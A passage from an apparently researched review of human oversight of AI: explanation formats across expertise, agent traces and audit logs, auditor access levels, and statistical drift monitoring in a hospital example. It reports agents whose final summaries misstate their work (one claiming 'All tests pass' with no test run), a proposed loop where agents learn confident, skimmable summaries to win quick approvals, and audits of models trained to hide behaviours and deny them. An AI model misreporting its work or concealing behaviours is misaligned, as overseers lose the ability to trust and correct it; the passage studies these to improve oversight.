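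The same participants struggled with shaded bands showing how uncertain the tool's staffing forecasts were. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band when they should have compared its width, even with a note explaining how to read it. Their confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of seven when the bands appeared. Lower confidence may be reasonable when a forecast is uncertain, but not if it comes from misreading the chart. Most participants were experienced planners, which suggests that knowing a job well doesn't necessarily prepare someone to read a statistical display about it.

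### Expertise as a moderator

Whether explanations help novices or experts more depends partly on whether the advice is correct. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave X-rays with written advice to radiologists and to doctors in internal and emergency medicine. Some also saw annotations on the image. Nicolson and colleagues report that the non-specialists could benefit from explanations, while the specialists showed no significant improvement. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that the researchers wanted further work on how to help non-specialists without encouraging blind overreliance. All the advice in the experiment was correct, so the annotations would have produced the same benefit if they had only made people agree more often.

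Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, included wrong advice. In their first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether moles were melanomas. Each saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right on ten. The AI's verdict and its confidence came alone, with a heatmap, with similar images or with a language model's written explanation. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

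| Shown with the verdict | All cases | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Compared with showing only the verdict and confidence, adding written explanations raised accuracy by another 4.8 points when the advice was right and lowered it by another 6.5 when it was wrong. The explanations would therefore make people less accurate overall if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. They seldom described signs of disease that weren't there, but they often described ambiguous features as if they clearly met a textbook criterion, an error that a lay reader can hardly detect.

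The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task, which was to name up to three diagnoses for each photograph from hundreds of skin diseases. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The verdict and confidence raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and written explanations raised it by 17.7, the smallest gain of the four formats. Wrong advice barely affected the physicians.

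Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports Xu's explanation for the contrast. Clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while people without training use the explanation to form an opinion. That is plausible, but the physicians' apparent resistance to wrong advice has a simpler explanation. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only when the person would otherwise have been right. The AI was wrong on about 2.5 of each physician's 12 cases. If physicians did as well on those cases as on the others, each would have got about 0.3 of them right without the advice, compared with about 1.4 for each member of the public. The physicians may have resisted the bad advice, or they may have followed it and replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

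To compare people on the same task, Xu and colleagues also tested 320 medical students on the physicians' cases. A higher proportion of students were "deferential", meaning that they got answers right only when the AI was right. This comparison is fairer, but the measure mixes deference with lack of skill, because a student who ignored the AI and could not diagnose the cases it got wrong would also count as deferential.

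Written explanations did help the physicians in one way, because their confidence matched their accuracy better with the explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). This could matter in practice, because a doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can ask a colleague. However, among physicians given written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher when the AI's advice came before their own judgement. The order made no measurable difference to final accuracy in either experiment, which is broadly in line with the heart-sound trial.

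### Explanations written for an audience

The studies so far gave the same explanations to readers who differed in skill. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that rewrites one explanation for clinicians, patients and data scientists. The system starts from a fixed record of a prediction about diabetes or stroke, including the score for each factor. One language model plans the text for a given audience, a second writes it, and a third checks it against the record and can send it back for revision up to twice.

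The versions differ in content as well as tone. The patient versions move up factors that a person can change, such as body mass index, by 0.62 places on average, and move down fixed factors, such as age. This may suit someone who wants to know what to do, but it also implies that the changeable factors influenced the model's output more than they did. Simplifying the texts for patients also seemed to make them less accurate. When a language model extracted from each text whether each factor had raised or lowered the risk, its answers matched the record 70% of the time for patient texts and almost always for the others. Some of that difference may come from vague wording that is hard to classify.

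Fifteen people took part in the human test, five from each audience. They rated six texts written for their own group on a five-point scale:

| | Patients | Data scientists | Clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understood the factors | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Useful | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Increased trust | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

Participants rated only the text written for their own audience, so the clinicians' high scores could mean that their version suited them or that they would have liked any of the three. The test also did not check whether participants understood the prediction. Three language models compared the versions and matched every text to its intended audience, but this is much easier than determining whether a text helps that audience. The models ranked the system first for clinicians and patients, but ranked a single prompt that named the audience higher for data scientists.

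*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that explains plans for teams of robots and people on building sites and farms. It adjusts the detail, tone and layout for AI experts, experts in fields such as finance, and non-experts. Five computer scientists tried to identify the intended audience of 72 explanations. They were right 49.8% of the time for the building site and 62.4% for the farm, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. They recognised only 23% of the farm explanations meant for non-experts, perhaps because the texts kept terms like "Pareto optimality". The five were not the intended readers, so the test does not show whether non-experts would recognise the versions written for them.

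In a separate survey, 32 people read an explanation of a plan, stated their preferences and received a revised version. Most said the new version helped them understand the plan better, but Vázquez and colleagues did not test whether it did. Everyone was also reading about the same plan for the second time, so rereading the first version might have helped too. Ratings of detail, tone and layout rose more often than they fell among AI experts and non-experts, but fell more often than they rose among the four domain experts.

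Readers may also use an explanation in ways its designer never intended. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI judged robots that explained their actions in everyday terms, only announced each action, or gave numbers. Both groups trusted the numbers too much. People with AI training thought the numbers would help them diagnose faults, even when they could not say what the numbers meant, while people without it took them as a sign that the robot was intelligent. The study examined perceptions and did not test decisions, but it suggests that giving technical readers more technical detail doesn't by itself protect them from overreliance.

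### Does the best format change with the reader?

To show that roles need different formats, a study has to find that format A works better than format B for one role and worse for another:

$$A_1 - B_1 > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_2 - B_2 < 0$$

Here *A*₁ is how well people in the first role perform with format A, and so on. Finding that clinicians like a text written for clinicians, or that novices gain more than experts from the same annotations, does not show that different roles need different formats. If everyone did best with annotations, a hospital could show them to everyone.

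None of these studies demonstrates such a crossover in people's performance. Xu and colleagues come closest. Written explanations beat the verdict and confidence alone by 2.9 points among members of the public and trailed them by 8.1 among physicians. But the two groups did different tasks, the formats did not differ significantly in overall accuracy among the public, and the physicians' difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.27). Xu and colleagues found firmer evidence that written explanations made lay people lose more accuracy when the AI was wrong.

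Musicco and colleagues' language-model judges ranked the texts differently depending on the intended reader. They rated the texts written for patients far above average for patients and far below average for data scientists. These ratings are judgments of which text suits a reader, made by models that never had to use the texts.

Even a clear result from Xu and colleagues would mainly concern expertise rather than role. The trials with professionals mostly compare people who have the same role but different expertise, such as a trainee and a senior radiologist who both check flags at night. The claims in the role schemes are about different jobs, even when the same person does both, as when a senior radiologist checks flags on Monday and reviews the tool's monthly errors on Tuesday.

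A hospital could separate the two by recruiting only experienced radiologists. It would randomly assign half to judge single flags and half to decide whether the tool had deteriorated, then randomly give people in each group either explanations of single flags or a trend summary. Explanations would probably help with flags and summaries with deterioration, but this is worth testing because the heart-sound trial shows that obvious remedies can fail. A useful experiment would also compare aids whose effects are harder to predict, such as heatmaps and similar scans, in both jobs.

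If each format's advantage were 0.2 standard deviations, about twice Haag's average, such a trial would need roughly 390 people per format in each job, or nearly 1,600 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting each difference. Having everyone try both formats would reduce that number considerably, but what people learned from one format might affect how they used the other.

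## Experiments on audit trails and agent action logs

The trial proposed above leaves out the compliance officer, who works mainly from records of past events. The record of one case can fit in half a dozen lines for a classifier such as the head CT tool, but an AI agent's record may cover dozens of steps before the agent delivers anything. Recent experiments on how well people read such records have tested the kind of people who use agents, so they provide only indirect evidence about compliance officers.

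### What a usable record contains

To reconstruct the case of the 71-year-old man, the compliance officer needs the scan, the tool's version and threshold, the score, the explanation exactly as the radiologist saw it, and her decision and the reason for it, all linked by a shared case number. The invented audit trail lacks the threshold and the text of the explanation. If the hospital had lowered the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 that week, the trail would not show why radiologists were seeing more flags.

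An agent's record also has to cover what happened between the request and the answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) divides each step into the agent's written reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and the result. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, a tool that also records the time and the state of the task before and after each action. It distinguishes 12 kinds of action, including reading a file, running a command, handing work to another agent and asking the user for permission.

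Suppose the clinical safety officer wants to know how many bleeds the CT tool failed to flag this month, a figure missing from her trend summary. She gives the job to an agent that can search the hospital's records:

| Step | Action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | List this month's unflagged head CT scans | 1,054 scans |
| 2 | Ask for permission to read final diagnoses | Safety officer approves |
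| 3 | Look up the final diagnosis for each scan | 962 found |
| 4 | Count the diagnoses of bleeding | 7 |
| 5 | Write the answer | "The tool missed seven bleeds this month." |

Each line would also need a time, the agent's version and identifiers for the run and the step. If the agent had passed step 3 to a second agent, the two logs would need an identifier linking them. Otherwise nobody could later tell which agent had read the patients' diagnoses, or on whose authority. The record of the approval in step 2 should include what the officer saw when she agreed. Logs from different suppliers are hard to combine because their formats differ. According to Huo and colleagues, some companies have begun to adopt shared conventions from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does.

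### Why a complete log is not yet an explanation

The agent's answer is unreliable because it found final diagnoses for only 962 of the 1,054 scans and treated the other 92 as if they showed no bleeding. Both numbers are in the log, but no line stands out because no command failed, and the officer has to compare the numbers and realise what the difference means.

Such clues are much harder to find in real logs. Huo and colleagues report that agents fixing software often take more than 40 steps, and that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. A conventional program often stops with an error message near the fault, but an agent can misread an instruction at the first step, carry on, and produce a plausible wrong answer at the last. The log gives the order of events but doesn't identify the step that caused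 the failure. The 12 experienced users whom Yan and colleagues interviewed also complained that their logs showed symptoms, such as a failed command, and that they had to work out the cause themselves.

More thorough logging would not solve two further problems. The reasoning in a log may be no more faithful than a language model's other explanations of its own behavior. A log also lists only what the agent did, but the important fact may be that the agent never tried something, such as looking for the 92 missing diagnoses in another system.

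### Checking an agent's answer from its trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find an agent's errors. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who knew something about agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser for a person. Its trace describes the plan and each action in text, with summaries and screenshots.

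In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could intervene whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often (six times) because the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none got the right figure. In another task, the agent had to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. Five of ten attempts failed, mostly because the agent had not scrolled down to one section of the page.

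A third task, ordering a pizza, went wrong only once. The log incorrectly recorded that the agent had put three items in the basket, which held two, and the participant believed the log. An audit trail that relies on an agent's descriptions of its actions could contain similar errors, so it should also store what the website or database returned.

Participants found the traces long and repetitive. Several concentrated on the final result, or opened the trace only when something in the answer looked odd. The second study therefore tried three shorter displays, each for tasks that the agent had already finished:

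- A **flowchart** showed the agent's main steps in order.
- A **cited text** gave the answer with a brief justification, linked to screenshots.
- A **checklist** set out what a right answer required and which assumptions the agent had made, for instance that nobody in the family wanted to bring guests.

| | Flowchart | Cited text | Checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
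| Right answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

The figures for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 catches out of 23, so chance could explain much of the difference. Each display also had its own three tasks, which the researchers had not balanced for difficulty, so the checklist's wrong answers may have been easier to spot. People using the checklist also took longer and went back to the full trace more often, so extra checking may have helped as much as the format.

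Many participants who accepted wrong answers said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart of the hospital agent's work would look just as reasonable, because listing scans, looking up diagnoses and counting bleeds is the right procedure. A checklist might include the line "every unflagged scan has a final diagnosis", and checking it would reveal the missing diagnoses.

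But someone has to write that checklist line and decide whether to tick it. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the trace recorded it as met, even if the agent had not met it. In real use, software that built a checklist from the hospital agent's own account could put a tick beside the 92 missing diagnoses.

For the final study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace:

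| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when missing an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new interface helped people find errors about 40 seconds faster, a medium-sized effect (−0.65 standard deviations) whose 95% interval includes zero. It did not help them find more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that other participants had rejected. The paper does not report how many wrong answers people caught, but the counts follow from its averages.

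The most worrying result is that a useful difference in confidence disappeared with the new interface. With the ordinary trace, people were clearly less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. An overseer who asks for a second opinion when she feels unsure would have lost that signal. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 11 missed errors in each condition. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this change. They also note that participants could use the web freely and that many did the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference in accuracy between the displays.

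### When people check the wrong thing

Confidence was no better a guide when people could test the agent's work directly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the supplied checks but broke a requirement. One program, for example, ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

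The participants had not been idle. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this route. The largest drop-off was between making any check and making a relevant one. Many people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. To expose the billing defect, they had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero.

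The amount of typing and mouse movement did not distinguish people who fixed a defect from those who missed it. People who fixed one spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes, against 5.8), but repairing code takes time, so some of the difference may be a result of finding the defect.

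This is a problem for anyone who audits overseers. The invented trail shows that the radiologist had the scan open for nearly five minutes before she rejected the flag. A compliance officer can conclude that she had time to look, but not that she looked at the right thing. A record of her clicks would add little. The officer would learn more from the reason she gave, "calcification", because another radiologist can check it against the scan.

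A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task where the agent's code had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive.

### Looking up a fact and judging a result

Two other tests of trace displays had much better results. One tested VibeTrace, which draws each coding-agent session as a branching diagram and marks failed actions in red. Yan and colleagues gave 20 people with experience of coding agents ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real sessions. People answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace, taking an average of 44 seconds, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the ordinary text log.

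*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that separates an agent's reasoning, its tool requests and their results, and shows how long each part of the work took. Eight people answered questions about two long research tasks, one in AgentGUI and one in an existing dashboard. AgentGUI reduced the average time per question from 145 to 90 seconds and raised accuracy from 80% to 93%. In both studies, the developers tested their own display on a small sample, but the gains were large and both teams measured accuracy as well as speed.

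These results are compatible with the finding that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface did not help users catch more errors, because the tasks were different. In the two favourable tests, the trace contained the answers to the questions. Anyone asked which step caused a failure also learns that something failed. An overseer who has to decide whether an agent's result is right is not told whether anything failed. She has to think of the question herself, and the trace may not contain the answer.

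Almost anyone could count the diagnoses in the hospital agent's log, and a clearer display would make counting faster. But the safety officer who reads "The tool missed seven bleeds this month" must first think to ask whether every scan had a diagnosis. Marking failed actions in red would not prompt her to ask, because the log contains none.

The stages in the programming study give a rough idea of how much a better display could achieve. Suppose it made all relevant evidence easy to obtain and understand, so that everyone who made a relevant check also recognised the defect. If people then repaired defects at the same rate as before, they would have fixed

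$$40 \times \tfrac{26}{30} \approx 35$$

of the 71 by this route, instead of 26. If the display stayed the same but everyone made a relevant check, they would have fixed

$$71 \times \tfrac{26}{40} \approx 46.$$

The second figure is probably optimistic, because the people who never made a relevant check may also have been worse at the later stages. Still, it suggests that prompting overseers to ask the right question could matter more than helping them find the answer. Faster lookup still helps compliance officers, who often know from the rules what to ask, such as whether somebody approved access to the diagnoses.

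### Agents' summaries of their own work

Most people will read an agent's closing message before its log, if they read the log at all. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on such summaries. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a message referred to about 9% of the agent's actions. A language model that saw only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, measured by how many actions of each broad type it listed.

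The 9% figure mostly reflects the brevity of the messages. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical message made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions, however honest they were. A good summary leaves out most of the log but keeps the important parts. The study found only a weak sign that messages left out important parts. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, messages omitted 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

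Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether messages describe what the agent planned instead of what it did. Write *P* for the sequence of actions in the plan, *L* for the log and *R* for the report, and let LCS be the length of the longest sequence of actions that two of them share in the same order. Then

$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|} \qquad\qquad \text{repair} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P) - \mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

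Suppose the hospital agent had planned four actions: list the scans, look up diagnoses, search a second system for missing ones, and count the bleeds. It skipped the third, so divergence is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. If its report still described all four, repair would be (4 − 3)/4, also 0.25. A positive repair value means the report resembles the plan more than the log.

Repair was positive in 39% of sessions and tended to be higher when the agent departed further from its plan (a correlation of 0.55). Part of this association follows from the definitions, because repair cannot be positive when an agent carries out every planned step in order. Anything its report shares with the plan must then also be in the log. The finding still supports the earlier warning about relying on plans. Agents also dropped about 28% of their planned steps on average, which supports the same warning.

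The study could not establish how often agents make false claims. The researchers used a language model to judge whether the log supported the claims that simple matching rules could not settle. When they checked 99 of these claims by hand, they found support for 36%, whereas the model had found support for 67%, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The 36% is not an overall rate either, because the sample contained only claims that were hard to match.

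One agent reported "All tests pass" although its log contained only searches through the test files, not a test run. If an agent reports seven missed bleeds, the safety officer can at least trace that number to a step. A claim that it has "checked all the results" should link to the action that checked them, and the display could show when no such action exists.

### Building the explanation from the log

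Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, propose a method that makes these links. It works in four stages:

1. A language model divides the user's request into separate requirements.
2. At each step of the log, a language model proposes whether the agent is acting as if a requirement is met, and whether the log contains evidence for that. It has to cite the specific entries.
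3. Fixed rules discard citations that do not exist or are of the wrong kind, then compare the agent's behaviour with the remaining evidence.
4. A language model writes an account in plain language, using only the resulting report.

For the hospital agent, one requirement would be to compare every unflagged scan with a final diagnosis. The agent starts counting bleeds at step 4 as if it had met that requirement, but step 3 returned only 962 diagnoses. The method should label the requirement "ungrounded", and the written account would mention the missing diagnoses.

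The label could change if the agent had written "all scans now have a diagnosis" in its notes. The method separates evidence in the agent's own text from evidence from tools, but either is enough for behaviour and evidence to count as consistent. The report would label the requirement "self grounded", so a careful reader should also check those entries.

The researchers tested the method on 548 logs of agents answering questions, and a human annotator wrote reference reports for 32 of them. The method's reports correctly captured 82% of the requirements in these references, compared with 6% for reports that a language model wrote in a single attempt using the same template. Any mistake in an entry counted as a miss. The annotator used the method's own categories, which may have favoured the method. Human raters judged about half of the accounts that a language model wrote directly from the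 log to be unfaithful to it, but none of the accounts based on the method's reports.

So a language model should probably not summarise a long log unaided. But Vineis and colleagues do not claim to assess whether the agent's answer is correct, and they can explain only what somebody logged. They also measured the quality of the accounts but did not test whether the accounts helped readers catch more errors. This is worth testing, because a faithful, well-written account of a sensible but flawed process could still reassure people.

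### The argument that agent design weakens overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way developers now build and use agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Users have to pursue their own goals while approving an agent's actions, following its plan and anticipating harm. Agents produce material faster than anyone can review it and repeatedly ask for permission, so people start to approve without reading. Over months, people who hand over the work also lose the practice they need to recognise mistakes in it.

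They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, a tired user's quick approval counts as a success. The agent may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later approvals even quicker.

Mitchell and colleagues think richer logs and better explanations would help but would not be enough to solve the problem, because reading a log takes the same attention and expertise that heavy use of agents erodes, and no display can remove the fatigue of a long session. They recommend changes to the work itself. Overseers could record their own view before they see the agent's, review related actions together, and regularly do the task without AI. Organisations could plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them, and check agents' summaries against the raw logs.

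The argument is plausible, but some parts are better supported than others. The experiments with traces confirm that people miss errors. However, participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study missed 11 of 24 wrong answers in sessions of about an hour, so long-term loss of skill is not needed to explain such failures. Much of the evidence for that loss comes from early studies and self-reports. In the programming study, participants even improved over a short period, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions performed. Practice may explain some of that improvement, but the result fits the earlier suggestion that overseers need feedback to improve.

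Planted errors would give overseers feedback and measure their performance. The hospital could occasionally give its radiologists an old scan that has a confirmed diagnosis and on which the tool mistook calcium for blood. It would then learn how often they accept a flag that is known to be wrong, which logs of ordinary work don't show. Two risks are that test scans delay real patients and that managers use the results to punish staff. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

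### What specialist auditors can see

An auditor from outside the hospital may not have the log at all. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators by what they hold:

| Access | Typical investigator | What they can examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White-box | The model's owner | Model parameters, training data, training settings |
| Grey-box | An organisation that uses another company's model | Logs, prompts, agent traces, settings of the surrounding software |
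| Black-box | An outside regulator or incident team | Inputs, outputs and visible behaviour |

For the head CT tool, these would be the maker, the hospital and the regulator. The hospital can show that flags on scanner B have become less reliable. Only the maker can check whether most of the bleeds in the training data came from one type of scanner, which might have taught the model to treat that scanner's artefacts as a sign of bleeding. The regulator could test the tool with altered scans but would need the maker's cooperation to see more.

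The terms for levels of access are not standard. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box access means a limited view of the model's internal values or permission to retrain it on new data. A contract that gives an auditor "grey-box access" should therefore list the records the auditor will receive. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluations currently have only black-box access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says that competition is making companies less willing to share details of their data and models.

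A 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues suggested that an audit's success can depend on what the auditors can access. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Because only one team had this limited access, the result might reflect that team's skill or luck. The exercise also doesn't show whether access to the parameters or to the data made the difference.

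A later and much larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), suggests a different conclusion. The researchers trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. The auditors were AI agents, not people. Each could chat with the model, usually had one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

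With chat alone, the agents succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings of texts, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. This requires only black-box access, meaning access to inputs and outputs, though a supplier might not let outsiders query a model in that way. Tools for examining the model's internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easier to audit, but didn't help with the harder ones.

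None of the tools gave the agents the training data, so the test does not contradict the 2025 exercise. The data may be what helped those three teams most. Human specialists may also use internal tools better than these agents did. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence that the agents failed to use, because they seldom called the tool, could not separate the evidence from noise, or did not turn it into a hypothesis. The programmers who ran a revealing test but overlooked the result had much the same difficulty.

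## Evidence on trend summaries and performance monitoring

Audit trails and agent traces record cases one at a time. Some problems are too small to show up in a single case, and overseers can find them only by looking at many cases together. Examples include drift (a change over time in a system's inputs or accuracy), lower accuracy for one group of patients, and a change in how often staff override the system.

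### A change that one radiologist cannot see

Suppose a larger hospital than the one in the running example uses the head CT tool on 500 scans a week. Its radiologists override the tool in 4% of cases, either by rejecting a flag or by reporting a bleed that the tool did not flag. The safety officer therefore expects 20 overrides a week. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{500 \times 0.04 \times 0.96} \approx 4.4$$

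A control chart plots such a count against limits that it would rarely cross by chance. The upper limit is usually three standard deviations above the expected value. Here that limit is about 33, so a week with 35 overrides raises an alarm. If nothing had changed, a count above 33 would occur about once in nine years.

If the true rate had risen to 7%, the average would be 35 overrides a week, and the chart would probably raise an alarm within two weeks. A radiologist who reads 25 of the 500 scans would override the tool an average of 1.75 times a week instead of once. She could not notice the change, because even at the old rate she would override the tool at least twice in about a quarter of weeks.

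Real counts usually vary more than this formula assumes, for instance because a sceptical colleague works only some weeks. A hospital should therefore check the limits against its own past figures.

Overall figures can hide differences between groups. If one bleed in ten appears on scanner B, and the tool goes from flagging 95% of those bleeds to 75%, the overall share flagged falls only from 95% to 93%. A separate chart for each scanner would show the problem much more clearly, but every extra chart adds false alarms. Together, 20 independent charts like the one above would raise a false alarm about every five months. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, point to statistical procedures that limit false alarms when a hospital runs many monitors at once.

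### Adding up small excesses

A rise from 4% to 5% is harder to detect. The average count would be 25, well below the limit, and the chart would take about 22 weeks on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart detects such a change sooner because it carries each week's excess into the next:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 22.5)$$

Here *x*ₜ is the number of overrides in week *t*, and 22.5 is halfway between the old average of 20 and the new one of 25. At the old rate, most weeks fall short of 22.5 and the running total keeps returning to zero. At the new rate, it grows by 2.5 a week on average. Suppose the hospital sets the alarm to sound when the total passes 20:

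| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides | 24 | 27 | 25 | 23 | 28 | 26 | 25 |
| Running total | 1.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 14.5 | 18.0 | 20.5 |

No single week comes near 33, but the alarm sounds in week 7. With these settings, the chart would take eight or nine weeks on average to detect the rise, and it would give false alarms no more often than the ordinary chart. The ordinary chart would detect a large, sudden jump slightly sooner, so a hospital might run both.

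Statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the average time until an alarm. They first fix how long a chart should run without a false alarm, then compare how quickly each one detects real shifts of different sizes (*A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions*, 2025). The review found no research that compared newer AI-based charts with traditional ones this way.

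*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used CUSUM charts to monitor a model's performance in groups that were under-represented or for which it worked less well. The study simulated the drift, and chart settings that detected it sooner also raised more false alarms. At the CT hospital, an alarm level below 20 would likewise shorten the eight-week wait, but the safety officer would investigate more changes that turned out to be chance.

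Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) warn in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* that a slow decline in a medical AI system's performance may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. They also describe calibration drift, in which a model still ranks patients correctly but its stated probabilities no longer match actual outcomes. A study of models that predicted kidney injury found this kind of drift over nine years. If it happened to the CT tool, scans with bleeds would still score higher than scans without, but the fixed threshold of 0.60 might flag far too many scans or too few.

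### What an override rate mixes together

A chart can show that overrides have increased, but it cannot show whether the tool or the staff changed. Let *e* be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that radiologists override, and *f* the share of right outputs that they override anyway. Then

$$\text{override rate} = e\,c + (1-e)\,f$$

Two invented changes show why this matters:

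| | Before | Staff become sceptical | Tool gets worse and staff trust it more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs (*e*) | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Wrong outputs overridden (*c*) | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Right outputs overridden (*f*) | 1% | 4.2% | 1% |
| Override rate | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| Wrong outputs accepted each week | 10 | 10 | 35 |

The chart would probably trigger an alarm about the sceptical staff, although they accept no more errors than before. It would not trigger one when the number of accepted errors more than tripled. The last column is plausible, since only six of the 48 people in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound trial mentioned unprompted that their AI had become less reliable.

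Gaube and colleagues ask the people responsible for systemic oversight to work out what caused a change. The cause might be model drift, a mismatch between the tool's training data and the hospital's patients, an interface that encourages misuse, or overworked or poorly trained staff. Splitting the figures by scanner and by radiologist would narrow down the possibilities. The hospital would also have to read a sample of the overridden cases and compare the outputs that radiologists accepted with the final diagnoses, because only that comparison can reveal the 35 errors.

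### Rare errors behind a good average

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) uses a constructed example to show that a good average can hide dangerous errors. An AI "judge", a model that grades another system's output, checks 100 clinical notes for a missing emergency instruction. It disagrees with clinicians on ten of them, passing five unsafe notes and failing five safe ones. If the five it wrongly passed are the only unsafe notes, the judge agrees with clinicians 90% of the time but catches none of the dangerous cases, and a manager who saw only the agreement rate would have no sign of the problem.

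Errors of the same kind can also differ in severity. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated an AI worst when it missed someone on the tracks right in front of the train. In an ordinary accuracy figure, that miss would count the same as any other. A trend summary for the CT tool could at least list missed bleeds that needed surgery separately from tiny, harmless ones.

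Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend three checks for AI judges, all of which a hospital could adapt:

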